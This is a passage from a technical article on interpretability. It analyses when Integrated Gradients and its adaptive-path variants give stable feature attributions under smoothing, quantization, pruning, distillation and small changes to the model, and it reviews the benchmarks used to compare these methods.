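A short step makes the first term large, and a long step makes the second term large. The best choice is $s = 2\sqrt{e/M}$, which makes both terms equal to $\sqrt{eM}$ and gives

$$|h'(z)| \le 2\sqrt{eM} .$$

This is Landau's inequality, which holds at every point of an interval at least $2\sqrt{e/M}$ long, including points in the middle that don't have room for a full step in either direction. If outputs agree to within 0.01 and $M$ is 1, the slopes differ by at most 0.2, and so do the attributions of a feature that moves from 0 to 1. Because of the square root, halving this bound requires outputs four times as close.

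For $F_n$, compared with the model that always returns 0, $e$ is $1/n$ and $M$ is $n^3$, so the inequality limits the slope to at most $2n$. The actual slope on the path is $n$, half that limit. As $n$ grows, the curvature grows much faster than the outputs shrink. If a sequence of models has converging outputs and one fixed limit on the curvature of their differences, its IG attributions must also converge.

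The outputs also have to be close at points beside the path. In the example with $e = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, the argument uses outputs at points 0.2 apart in a single feature. The two-thermometer models that return $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree everywhere on the path and have no curvature, but they fail this condition because they disagree when only one thermometer's reading changes.

If the functions are convex, the approximations' curvature need not be limited. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's 1970 textbook *Convex Analysis* proves that if differentiable convex functions converge to a differentiable function at every point of an open convex region, their gradients also converge, uniformly on any closed and bounded part of the region. IG attributions therefore converge whenever the path lies inside the region.

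The reason is that the graph of a convex function never bends downwards. Its slope at $z$ is at least the average slope over the step before $z$, and at most the average slope over the step after:

$$\frac{f(z) - f(z - s)}{s} \le f'(z) \le \frac{f(z + s) - f(z)}{s} .$$

The outer expressions contain only outputs, so they converge when the outputs do. Making $s$ small then narrows the gap between them, where the slope must lie. The ripples of $F_n$ are impossible here because they bend downwards half the time. If the limit's curvature is at most $M$, the same calculation as before bounds the gradient difference by $2\sqrt{eM}$, however sharply the approximations bend.

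Linear and logistic regression satisfy the convexity condition if the user explains the raw score, but most neural networks don't. The limit also has to be differentiable on the path. For example, $\max(x_1 + 1/n,\ x_2)$ and $\max(x_1,\ x_2 + 1/n)$ are both convex and converge to $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which isn't differentiable on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On that path, the first has attributions (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1) for every $n$, even though their outputs become arbitrarily close as $n$ grows.

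### Power series and softened kinks

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider two particular kinds of approximation that should give converging attributions. The first replaces a smooth model by its Taylor polynomial around the baseline, which keeps the terms of the model's power series up to some degree. IG credits each feature in proportion to its exponent in each term, so the attributions build up term by term. For $x_1e^{x_2}$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), they develop as follows:

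| Highest degree kept | First feature | Second feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.667 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 1.708 | 0.958 |
| All terms | 1.718 | 1 |

This convergence turns the monomial rule into a full characterization of IG. Once a method's attributions are fixed for every product of powers, requiring continuity also fixes them for the functions those products add up to.

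However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that the polynomials' derivatives converge everywhere in the box for any analytic model, which is too strong. An analytic function equals a power series near every point, but there may be no single series that converges to it across the whole box. For example, the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds to probabilities, has a series around 0 that converges only for log-odds between about −3.14 and 3.14. Suppose a sigmoid model's only feature is the log-odds, which goes from 0 to 4. The true attribution is 0.48, but the polynomials of degree 1, 3, 5 and 7 give 1.00, −0.33, 1.80 and −1.65, and higher degrees are even less accurate. The result holds if the series converges on a region that contains the whole box.

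Their second result is more useful for neural networks. It replaces every ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve with an adjustable sharpness $\alpha$:

$$s_\alpha(z) = \frac{\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha} .$$

The gap between softplus and ReLU is largest at $z = 0$, where it is $0.693/\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the smoothed network's outputs converge to the original's. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the smoothed network's IG attributions also converge to the original's, provided the path spends no time on kinks.

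The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Away from a kink, a ReLU's input is either positive or negative, so the softplus slope approaches the ReLU's slope of 1 or 0. The smoothed network's gradient therefore converges at almost every point of the path. Its size also stays below a fixed bound, because the softplus slope never exceeds 1. The integrals then converge by the dominated convergence theorem, even though the gradients may converge very slowly near the kinks.

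The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, shows both the theorem and its condition at work. The table gives the first feature's attribution after smoothing, with baseline (0, 0):

| Input | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 100$ | $\alpha = 1000$ | Original network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 0.069 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| (1, 1.01) | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.069 | 0 |
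| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Convergence is slower the closer the path stays to the kink. At $\alpha = 100$, the smoothed function is within 0.007 of the original everywhere, but for the input (1, 1.01), the first feature still gets more than a third of the credit.

Smoothing doesn't give a unique value for the missing attributions on the diagonal, because the result depends on how the programmer writes the function, as it does with automatic differentiation. The original version gives (0.5, 0.5) at every $\alpha$. Applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)) + x_2$ is also the maximum. When this version is smoothed, the slope for the first feature is $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac12$ everywhere on the diagonal, so the attributions are (1/3, 2/3) at every $\alpha$. The attributions therefore stay different even as the two smoothed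 networks converge to the same function.

### Small changes to the input

A small change in the input can also move all the credit between features, as it does for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ near the diagonal. An attribution method is Lipschitz continuous in the input if the change in its attributions is never more than some fixed multiple of the change in the input. To prove that IG can fail this condition for ReLU networks, Lundstrom and colleagues use the function $|x_1 - x_2|$ and baseline (0, 0). Take two inputs a distance $\epsilon$ apart, one on each side of the diagonal:

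| Input | Output | IG attributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(1,\ 1 + \epsilon/2)$ | $\epsilon/2$ | $(-1,\ 1 + \epsilon/2)$ |
| $(1,\ 1 - \epsilon/2)$ | $\epsilon/2$ | $(1,\ -1 + \epsilon/2)$ |

The output is the same for both inputs and close to zero, but each feature's attribution changes by 2, however small $\epsilon$ is.

If the gradient is itself Lipschitz continuous, this can't happen. Let $L$ be the gradient's Lipschitz constant, $M_i$ the steepest slope with respect to feature $i$, and $w_i$ the width of that feature's range. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that feature $i$'s attribution changes by at most

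$$M_i + \tfrac12 w_iL$$

times the distance the input moves. Moving the input changes the distance that feature $i$ travels, which accounts for the first term. It also shifts the path. A point halfway along moves half as far as the input does, and the average shift over the whole path is also half, which explains the ½ in the second term. For $x_1x_2$ on the unit square, the limit is 1.5, while the first feature's attribution never actually changes faster than 0.71 times the movement.

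Smoothing a network makes its gradient Lipschitz continuous, but the Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to $\alpha$. When the softplus curves are very sharp, the formal guarantee is therefore too weak to use, and the smoothed network's attributions can change almost as abruptly as those of the ReLU network.

By affine scale invariance, multiplying an input feature by 1.01 has the same effect on the attributions as multiplying its first-layer weights by 1.01, if the feature's baseline is zero. Suppose a network computes $\max(1.01x_1,\ x_2)$ and an engineer rounds the weight 1.01 to 1. For features between 0 and about 1, the output changes by at most about 0.01. IG is well defined for both networks, but at the input (1, 1.005) it gives attributions of (1.01, 0) for the original and (0, 1.005) for the rounded copy. Rounding has moved all the credit from the first feature to the second.

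Rounding the weights to more decimal places eventually makes the copy's attributions converge to the original's, for the same reason that sharper softplus curves do. At a point where no ReLU's input is exactly zero, a small enough change in the weights leaves the same ReLUs switched on, so the gradient changes only slightly. The attributions converge if almost every point on the path is like this. But no fixed precision is enough for every input, because some inputs have paths that stay arbitrarily close to a kink.

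### Quantized, pruned and distilled copies

Three common ways to make a network smaller are quantization, which rounds its weights to a few bits, pruning, which deletes weights or units, and distillation, which trains a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. These methods are mainly designed to preserve outputs or accuracy, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to preserve attributions.

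In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) tested quantization on five image classifiers. They fine-tuned each network to tell pizza from steak and bicycles from motorbikes, then made copies with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. They used Grad-CAM and LIME to make heat maps for each copy and compared them with the original's. LIME alters parts of a picture many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. The table shows the average correlation with the original's maps, where 1 is a perfect match.

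| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

Finer rounding brought the explanations closer to the original network's for every network and both methods, which fits the theory. But the choice of network mattered much more than the number of bits. EfficientNet-B0's explanations changed more at 8 bits than DenseNet161's did at 4. Oddly, the Grad-CAM maps of DenseNet161's two quantized copies correlated more strongly with each other (0.995) than either did with the original's, which simple rounding error wouldn't produce.

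The title overstates how similar the models were. Accuracy fell only slightly, but scores can change a lot with little loss of accuracy. For one bicycle picture, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits. By completeness, IG's attributions for the confidence must change after such a drop unless the baseline's output fell by the same amount. The study therefore shows that explanations can change when the labels mostly stay the same, which is weaker than showing that they change when the outputs are nearly identical.

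Rabbi and colleagues also tested whether the maps pointed to pixels that mattered to the network. They measured the network's confidence while removing pixels in order of importance and, separately, while adding them back in the same order. By this test, the quantized networks' maps were about as good as the originals'. With Grad-CAM, for example, the gap between the two confidence measures for DenseNet161 was 0.368 at full precision and 0.364 at 4 bits. So a map that changes after quantization may correctly describe the changed network, and an auditor then has to decide whether to explain the original or the copy in use.

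When quantization turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the Grad-CAM maps of the original and quantized networks were usually negatively correlated. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the quantized network was relying on different parts of the image. But if each map explains its own network's prediction, some negative correlation is expected, because with two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other.

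Pruning and distillation can alter heat maps too. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, compressed a 15.2-million-parameter network that identifies objects in photographs. For each correct prediction, they checked whether the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the object's outline. It did for 80.2% of the original network's correct predictions, about 75% after either of two kinds of pruning, and 67.3% after distillation to 0.29 million parameters.

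Park and colleagues suggest that a compressed network has to rely on shortcuts that people find hard to interpret. That may be right, but distillation could change the maps even without shortcuts, because it trains the small network to match outputs and leaves the gradients free. Their remedy addresses this directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the small network's map $M_s$ and the large network's map $M_t$, after scaling both to the same overall size:

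$$\beta\left\lVert \frac{M_s}{\lVert M_s\rVert} - \frac{M_t}{\lVert M_t\rVert}\right\rVert .$$

The number $\beta$ controls the penalty's strength. With this penalty, the distilled network's figure rose from 67.3% to 79.1%, almost the same as the original's. Because the penalty and the test both use Grad-CAM, the improvement might not carry over to other methods. A version for IG would have to match the gradients along the path from the baseline, which means evaluating both networks at many points for every training image.

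All these Grad-CAM results are also limited as evidence about path methods because Grad-CAM depends on a hidden layer, so its map can change even when the function doesn't. They show that compression changes explanations in practice, but not how much it would change IG attributions.

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) used a path method, layer IG, to compute attributions for hidden units instead of inputs. They tested five language models on yes-or-no questions and counted the units whose attributions were more than 80% of the highest. Llama-2-7B had 1,280 such units at 16 bits, 1,279 at 8 bits and 1,393 at 4 bits. From 16 bits to 4 bits, the count fell from 1,487 to 1,113 for Mistral-7B but rose from 966 to 1,104 for the smaller Phi-2.

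Singh and Sajjad saw no drastic change that would discourage quantization, but equal counts of important units don't mean that the same units are important. Llama-2-7B's totals at 16 and 8 bits differ by only one, yet the count in the first of the three layers they examined fell from 66 to 52, and gains in the other two roughly offset the loss. The counts also combine results from the whole dataset, so they can't show whether the attributions for any particular question stayed the same.

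Quantization may also affect what language models write when asked which words mattered to their answers. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested this on a small scale with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Quantization made these stated attributions less faithful on average, especially in the smaller models. This doesn't indicate how IG would behave, because IG integrates a model's gradients and doesn't use its written answers.

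Someone who has both the original and the copy can measure the change in IG directly. *Fine-Grained Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision Language Models* (2026) applies IG to the difference between the two models,

$$G(x) = f(x, w) - f(x, w^q),$$

where $w$ stands for the original weights and $w^q$ for the quantized ones. The baseline is a quantized version of the input, so the path is short, and the attributions show how each token's rounding error affects the gap between the models. To compare two ordinary explanations, an engineer can use the usual baseline instead. IG is linear, so its attributions for $G$ are then exactly the original's attributions minus the copy's.

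## Methods that search for their path

IG uses the same path for a model and its copy, which makes it valid to subtract the copy's attributions from the original's. Many newer methods instead use the model's gradients to choose a path, mainly to get cleaner heat maps, so two nearly identical models can have very different paths.

### Why researchers left the straight line

IG heat maps of photographs are often speckled, with credit scattered over pixels far from the object that the network recognised. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues blame part of this on the straight path. For one photograph, they plotted how fast the output changed along the path and how large the gradient was. After the first 30% of the path, the output hardly changed but the gradient stayed large, so the gradient must have been nearly perpendicular to the path.

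IG still multiplies each partial derivative by the change in its pixel. Where the output isn't changing, these products sum to zero across all the pixels. For a single pixel, they may not cancel along the path, because gradients at different points tend to be similar, so unwanted credit builds up. The ripple function $\sin(n^2(x-y))/n$ is an extreme case, with attributions of $n$ and $-n$ on a path where the output stays at 0.

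### Paths that ignore the model

Some variants replace the straight line with another path that depends only on the input and the baseline. Blur IG, for example, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it.

Spectral IG, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, introduced, adds broad shapes first and fine texture last. It treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix $\Delta$, one per colour channel, and splits it by singular value decomposition:

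$$\Delta = \sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

Each term is a pattern made from one column and one row of numbers. In natural images, patterns with large $\sigma_r$ tend to be broad structure and those with small $\sigma_r$ texture and noise. Pattern $r$ starts to appear at the fraction $s_r = (1-\omega)(1 - \sigma_r/\sigma_1)$ of the path and is complete at $s_r + \omega$. Kim and colleagues set the overlap $\omega$ to 0.4. Setting $\omega$ to 1 gives the straight-line path.

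Since neither path depends on the model, both methods keep IG's linearity and implementation invariance, and models with close gradients along the path still get close attributions. Oddly, though, Spectral IG can give positive or negative credit to a pixel that is the same in the baseline and the input, whereas IG always gives such a pixel zero. For example, in a four-pixel picture with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) and a black baseline, the last pixel is black at both ends of the path. But the first pattern includes some brightness there, so the path raises the pixel to about 0.41 and then lowers it back to 0.

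### Guided IG

Guided IG, the method that Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed, uses an adaptive path, which means that the model's gradients help to determine it. Ideally the path would minimise the total size of all contributions, counting negative ones as positive:

$$\ell = \sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}(t)\right| dt .$$

Finding this minimum would require knowing the model's behaviour everywhere, so Guided IG makes a greedy choice at each step:

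1. Compute the gradient at the current point, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest partial derivatives, ignoring sign.
3. Move the selected pixels towards their final values and leave the others alone. Each step covers an equal share of the total distance, added up over all pixels.
4. Credit each moved pixel with its partial derivative times its movement.
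5. Repeat until the picture matches the input.

Pixels to which the output is insensitive therefore move first, while their slopes are small. The user can also place $K$ evenly spaced anchors along the straight line and run the search from each anchor to the next. Many anchors keep the path close to the line, whereas without any it can go anywhere in the box between baseline and input.

### How a change of 0.001 moves a whole unit of credit

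A function with two features is enough to show the danger:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 + ax_1 + bx_2 ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The slopes are $x_2 + a$ and $x_1 + b$, so at the baseline they are $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is smaller, Guided IG moves the first feature. This raises the slope for the second feature and leaves the first feature's slope at $a$, so the search keeps moving the first feature until it reaches 1. The first feature gets $a$. The second then moves with a slope of $1 + b$ and gets $b + 1$. If $b$ is smaller, the order is reversed and the attributions are $(a + 1,\ b)$.

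If a model has $a = 0.100$ and $b = 0.101$, swapping the two values changes its output and its slopes by at most 0.001 anywhere in the square.

| $a$, $b$ | IG | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.100, 0.101 | (0.600, 0.601) | (0.100, 1.101) | (0.576, 0.625) |
| 0.101, 0.100 | (0.601, 0.600) | (1.101, 0.100) | (0.625, 0.576) |

IG gives $(a + 0.5,\ b + 0.5)$, which barely changes between the two models. Guided IG without anchors moves one unit of credit from the second feature to the first. Adding steps doesn't help, because each slope is constant while its feature moves, so the sums are already exact. The completeness gap is zero for both models.

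Adding $K$ anchors shrinks the jump to about $1/(K+1)$, because the search can then choose the order only within each of $K + 1$ small squares. But as more anchors are added, the attributions approach IG's, including their noise.

Every slope of $F$ is positive here, so on any monotone path $\ell$ equals the total rise in output, $a + b + 1$. All monotone paths are therefore equally good by the method's criterion, and the jump cannot be defended by saying that each model gets the path that suits it best. The search picks one of two extremes because of a difference of 0.001 at the first step.

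The choice of which feature moves first also depends on units. If an analyst records the first feature in units twice as large, its values halve and its slope doubles from 0.100 to 0.200. The second feature now has the smaller slope and moves first, so the attributions change from (0.100, 1.101) to (1.100, 0.101). Such a conversion does not change IG's attributions.

Kapishnikov and colleagues state that Guided IG satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the function's gradients. This is true in exact arithmetic, as long as the gradients exist, but rounding on a computer can break the invariance. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.3. The slopes tie, so Guided IG moves both features together, and each gets an attribution of 0.8. Now suppose a second program computes $0.3x_1$ as $0.1x_1 + 0.2x_1$. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly above 0.3, so the second feature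 moves first and the attributions become (1.3, 0.3). With IG, the same rounding error would change the attributions by less than a trillionth.

### Guided IG is not linear, and more steps may not settle it

Guided IG's attributions for a sum of two models do not always equal the sum of its attributions for each model, a question Kapishnikov and colleagues left open. For example, it gives (0, 2) for $x_1x_2 + x_2$ and (3, 0) for $x_1x_2 + 2x_1$, which add up to (3, 2), but it gives (4, 1) for the sum of the two functions.

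Under the repaired uniqueness theorem of Lundstrom and colleagues, a method that satisfies linearity and the theorem's other conditions cannot choose its paths based on the model. Guided IG does choose its path based on the model and meets the other conditions, so it must fail linearity for some pair of functions. An engineer therefore can't explain an ensemble by averaging the explanations of its members, or find the effect of quantization by applying Guided IG to the difference between the original and quantized networks.

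Nor does the result always settle as the steps get smaller. Consider

$$H(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 1.001x_2 - 2x_1x_2 ,$$

which is about 1 if exactly one feature is on and about 0 if both or neither are. IG gives (0, 0.001) at the input (1, 1). Guided IG gives (0.255, −0.254) with 200 steps and (−0.240, 0.241) with 202. The search alternates between the features until both slopes are close to zero near the centre of the square. Whichever feature it moves there keeps the smaller slope and runs ahead to 1, and the size of the step determines which feature that is. This flipping continues well past 1,000 steps. Both answers satisfy completeness exactly, so only comparing different step counts would reveal the problem.

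### Searching for the baseline too

Guided IG starts from a baseline that the user chose. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) introduces Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which finds its own baseline. AGI begins at the input, say a photograph of a dog, and picks a wrong class such as "cat". Each step changes every pixel by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the "cat" score. For each pixel, the method multiplies the slope of the "dog" score by the pixel's movement and adds up these products over all the steps. It stops when the network classifies the image as "cat" or when it reaches a step limit. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Pan and colleagues repeat this for 20 randomly chosen wrong classes and add the results.

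Pan and colleagues add because the class probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of the right class is minus the sum of the other classes' gradients. This is true at a single point. They simply assume that the equivalence carries over to the paths, which separate after the first step.

Each run satisfies completeness relative to its own endpoint, up to integration error, but the endpoint depends on where the model changes its answer. Suppose two networks both give "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the same photograph, but one switches to "cat" when that probability falls to 0.45 and the other when it falls to 0.30. The attributions must then sum to 0.45 for the first network and 0.60 for the second, so they differ even though the networks give the photograph the same output. *ABE* (2025) similarly criticizes AGI for following the decision boundary of a single model and lacking consistency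 across models.

The step size also limits how far the search can go. With a limit of 15 steps of 0.05, no pixel can move by more than 0.75, and halving the step without raising the limit halves this distance. Smaller steps can therefore end the search at a different point instead of making the same calculation more accurate.

### IG² reads a hidden layer

IG² also searches backwards from the input. In this method, which Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG2*, proposed, the user supplies a reference $x^r$ from another class. The search changes the input so that the network's internal representation of it approaches that of the reference. If $\tilde f(x)$ is the list of values in the network's next-to-last layer, each step moves a fixed distance in the direction that most quickly reduces

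$$\lVert \tilde f(x) - \tilde f(x^r) \rVert^2 .$$

The method uses the point where the search stops as the baseline and the route the search took as the path. It then adds up the output's gradient along that path. In practice, it averages the attributions over about ten baselines.

Zhuo and Ge claim implementation invariance, but they define two networks as functionally equivalent only if their hidden representations are equal as well as their outputs. Under the usual definition, which requires only equal outputs, the claim is false, and rescaling one unit is enough to show this.

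Suppose a network copies two features into hidden units, $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and returns $h_1h_2$. A second network uses $h_1 = 2x_1$ and returns $h_1h_2/2$. Both compute $x_1x_2$. Take the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), and let the steps be very small. In the first network the search reduces $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Both features shrink at the same rate, the path is straight, and each gets 1/2. In the second it reduces $4x_1^2 + x_2^2$, so $x_1$ shrinks faster and the path is the curve $x_1 = x_2^4$. The first feature's attribution is then

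$$\int x_2\,dx_1 = \int_0^1 x_2 \cdot 4x_2^3\,dx_2 = \frac45 ,$$

and the second gets 1/5.

The problem also occurs in networks with a linear last layer, which most classifiers have. If the two networks return $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1/2 + h_2$, both compute $x_1 + x_2$. When the search stops after travelling a distance of 1, the attributions are (0.71, 0.71) for the first network and about (0.89, 0.42) for the second. The totals also differ, because the searches end at different baselines. Zhuo and Ge's definition implies that using the output layer as the representation would restore implementation invariance. They also found that the choice of hidden layer affected IG² only slightly in one classifier, which suggests that the effect may often be modest in trained networks, although they didn't rescale any units.

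Their own toy example shows a separate problem with small steps. The function is $\max(x_1,\ x_2 - 1)$, with input (3, 3) and reference (0, 0). IG attributes the entire change in output to the first feature, because $x_1$ is the larger term along the whole straight line. If the IG² search uses the function's output as its representation, it lowers $x_1$ until the two terms are equal, at (2, 3), and then lowers the features in turn until it reaches (0, 1). In this zigzag, lowering the output by one step length takes two steps, one in each feature. But the formula counts the full length of both steps, because it uses the slope at the start of each step. The attributions come to about (3, 2), a total of 5, while the output changes by 3. With smaller steps, the zigzags are smaller but more numerous, and the gap stays at 2.

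### SAMP

Guided IG first moves the features with the smallest gradients, and SAMP does roughly the opposite. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* that a good path concentrates credit on a few indispensable features. They define the best path as the one whose attributions have the largest variance, so attributions of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) are better than (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

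There are far too many paths to check, even if each pixel changes only once. SAMP therefore multiplies each pixel's slope by how far it still is from its final value, and sets the pixels with the highest products to their final values. The argument that this comes close to the best path depends on the attributions along a path being random and almost independent, which is a strong assumption for neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

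For $F$ with $a = 0.100$ and $b = 0.101$, SAMP moves the second feature first and gives attributions of (1.100, 0.101). The first feature therefore gets the larger attribution, whereas under Guided IG the second does. Swapping $a$ and $b$ reverses SAMP's attributions.

An improved version, SAMP++, limits the size of each step so that the sums satisfy completeness more closely, and averages each gradient with earlier ones to avoid getting stuck on a poor route. With small steps and no averaging, the jump for $F$ disappears. As soon as one feature moves ahead, the other has the higher product, so the path stays near the diagonal and each feature gets about 0.6. For $H$, however, the second feature keeps the higher product until it reaches 1, which gives attributions of (−1, 1.001). Swapping the coefficients 1 and 1.001 again changes the output by at most 0.001, but the attributions become (1.001,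 −1).

### Keeping the path but changing the weights

Another group of methods leaves the path alone and changes how each step's credit is divided. As Myana and colleagues set out, if the output changes by $\delta f$ during a step, feature $i$ gets $w_i\,\delta f$, where the weights $w_i$ depend on the gradient $g$ and add up to 1. Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) uses

$$w_i = \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2} .$$

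*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) summarises the reasoning behind IDGI. Each step of the path has a part along the gradient $g$ and a part perpendicular to it. To a first approximation, only the part along the gradient changes the output, so IDGI treats the perpendicular part as noise. A move along the gradient that changes the output by $\delta f$ has length $\delta f/\lVert g\rVert$. Multiplying each feature's component of this move by that feature's slope gives IDGI's formula.

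Entropy-Regularized IG, the November 2026 method, softens these weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$, usually 3, controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. The method's weights are the most even (highest-entropy) of all weights that put at least a given amount of emphasis on sensitive features.

Both methods use the same path for every model, so no early choice can lead to different paths for different models. For $F$, each method gives both features about 0.6, and swapping $a$ and $b$ changes these values by at most about 0.002. Myana and colleagues also split the change in attributions caused by a small change to the input into a part due to the model's response and a part due to the weights, and prove that their bound on the second part shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$. The same reasoning should help when the model changes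 slightly instead of the input.

However, very large values of $\tau$ give every pixel the same share of the output change, so the attributions are perfectly stable but don't show which pixels the model uses. Even at $\tau = 3$, Entropy-Regularized IG violates the dummy axiom. For the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), it gives 0.58 to the first feature and 0.42 to the second, although the second has no effect on the output. If the output is multiplied by ten, almost all the credit goes to the first feature, so the shares depend on the units of the output.

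IDGI satisfies the dummy axiom, but neither IDGI nor Entropy-Regularized IG is linear. Any path method would give (2, 1) for $2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), but IDGI gives (2.4, 0.6) and Entropy-Regularized IG gives about (2.19, 0.81).

They also make the completeness check useless. The changes $\delta f$ add up to the total change in output whatever the weights are, so the gap is zero even with a single step. Users have to compare the individual attributions at different step counts to detect integration error.

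### What the benchmarks measure

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from two kinds of test. The first compares heat maps with outlines that people have drawn around the objects, and scores how well the attributions separate object pixels from background, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet photographs with the Inception network, Kapishnikov and colleagues scored IG at 0.655 and Guided IG without anchors at 0.712. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, scored 0.610. On Open Images photographs, the edge detector scored 0.606 and IG 0.557. A good score therefore shows that a heat map resembles the object's outline, but not necessarily that it highlights what the network used.

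The best number of anchors also varied by dataset. More anchors lowered Guided IG's score on ImageNet, but using 20 anchors instead of none raised it from 0.619 to 0.863 on retina scans for diabetic eye disease. On those scans, IG scored 0.833, and even the edge detector, at 0.643, scored higher than Guided IG without anchors.

The other kind reveals or removes pixels in order of attribution, as in the tests of Local Path Integration. Kim and colleagues subtract the network's average confidence during removal from the average during insertion, so higher is better. Their results for ImageNet cover most of the methods described here:

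| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| AGI | 0.164 | 0.226 | 0.217 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| SAMP | 0.288 | 0.281 | 0.309 |

The two methods whose paths don't depend on the model rank first and second on all three networks. If this result holds up, users can get a better score than IG without the instability of an adaptive path.

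The rankings change from study to study. On pictures of flowers with ResNet18, Kim and colleagues found SAMP ahead of Spectral IG, while IG² scored 0.019, far below IG's 0.177. Myana and colleagues tested a larger network, ResNet101, and found that Blur IG did worse than IG at insertion (0.310 against 0.395). Zhuo and Ge found IG² well ahead of IG and Guided IG on ImageNet, though it took about 13 times as long to run as IG. The overall results in each paper favour its own method, and the settings differ enough that the results are hard to combine.

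Entropy-Regularized IG beat the next-best method by only 0.44% on average in Myana and colleagues' insertion and removal tests. Its advantage in stability under small changes to the input was much larger, a factor of about 47, as one would expect from its evenly spread weights.

SAMP has an advantage in insertion and removal tests because its search closely resembles them. It inserts the pixels that seem to raise the output most, and the insertion test then inserts pixels in order of attribution. When Zhang and colleagues ran the search only from baseline to input, its insertion score was best, at 1.330. Running it only from input to baseline gave the best removal score, 0.108 (lower is better), but cut the insertion score to 0.659. By default, SAMP adds the attributions from both directions. Making the steps 20 times finer, which should bring the sums closer to true path integrals, worsened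 the removal score from 0.159 to 0.279, compared with 0.197 for IG.

It can also be unclear whether an improvement comes from the path. Zhuo and Ge tested this on pictures of defects in silicon wafers. Replacing IG's black baseline with the one that IG² finds, while keeping the straight-line path, raised the match with experts' outlines from 0.732 to 0.845. Using the IG² path as well raised it only to 0.849. The path mattered more in the insertion test, where the new baseline raised the score from 0.829 to 0.842 and adding the path raised it to 0.898.

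### Comparing models with these methods

None of these benchmarks replaces the model with an equivalent one. For that purpose, four properties matter more than the scores.

| Method | Complete? | Linear? | Depends only on the function? | Settles as steps shrink? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG, Blur IG, Spectral IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guided IG | Yes | No | Yes, apart from rounding | Not always |
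| AGI | Yes, for a baseline that varies with the model | No | Yes, with the same sampled classes | Not guaranteed |
| IG² | Not if the path zigzags across a kink | No | No | Not always |
| SAMP | With small steps | No | Yes, apart from rounding | Not guaranteed |
| IDGI | Yes, with any number of steps | No | Yes | Usually |
| Entropy-Regularized IG | Yes, with any number of steps | No | Yes | Usually |

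The entries assume that gradients exist wherever the method needs them. For AGI, the function includes the probabilities of all classes, because the search follows the probabilities of the incorrect classes. If the search followed logits instead, adding the same function to every logit could change the path without changing any probability.

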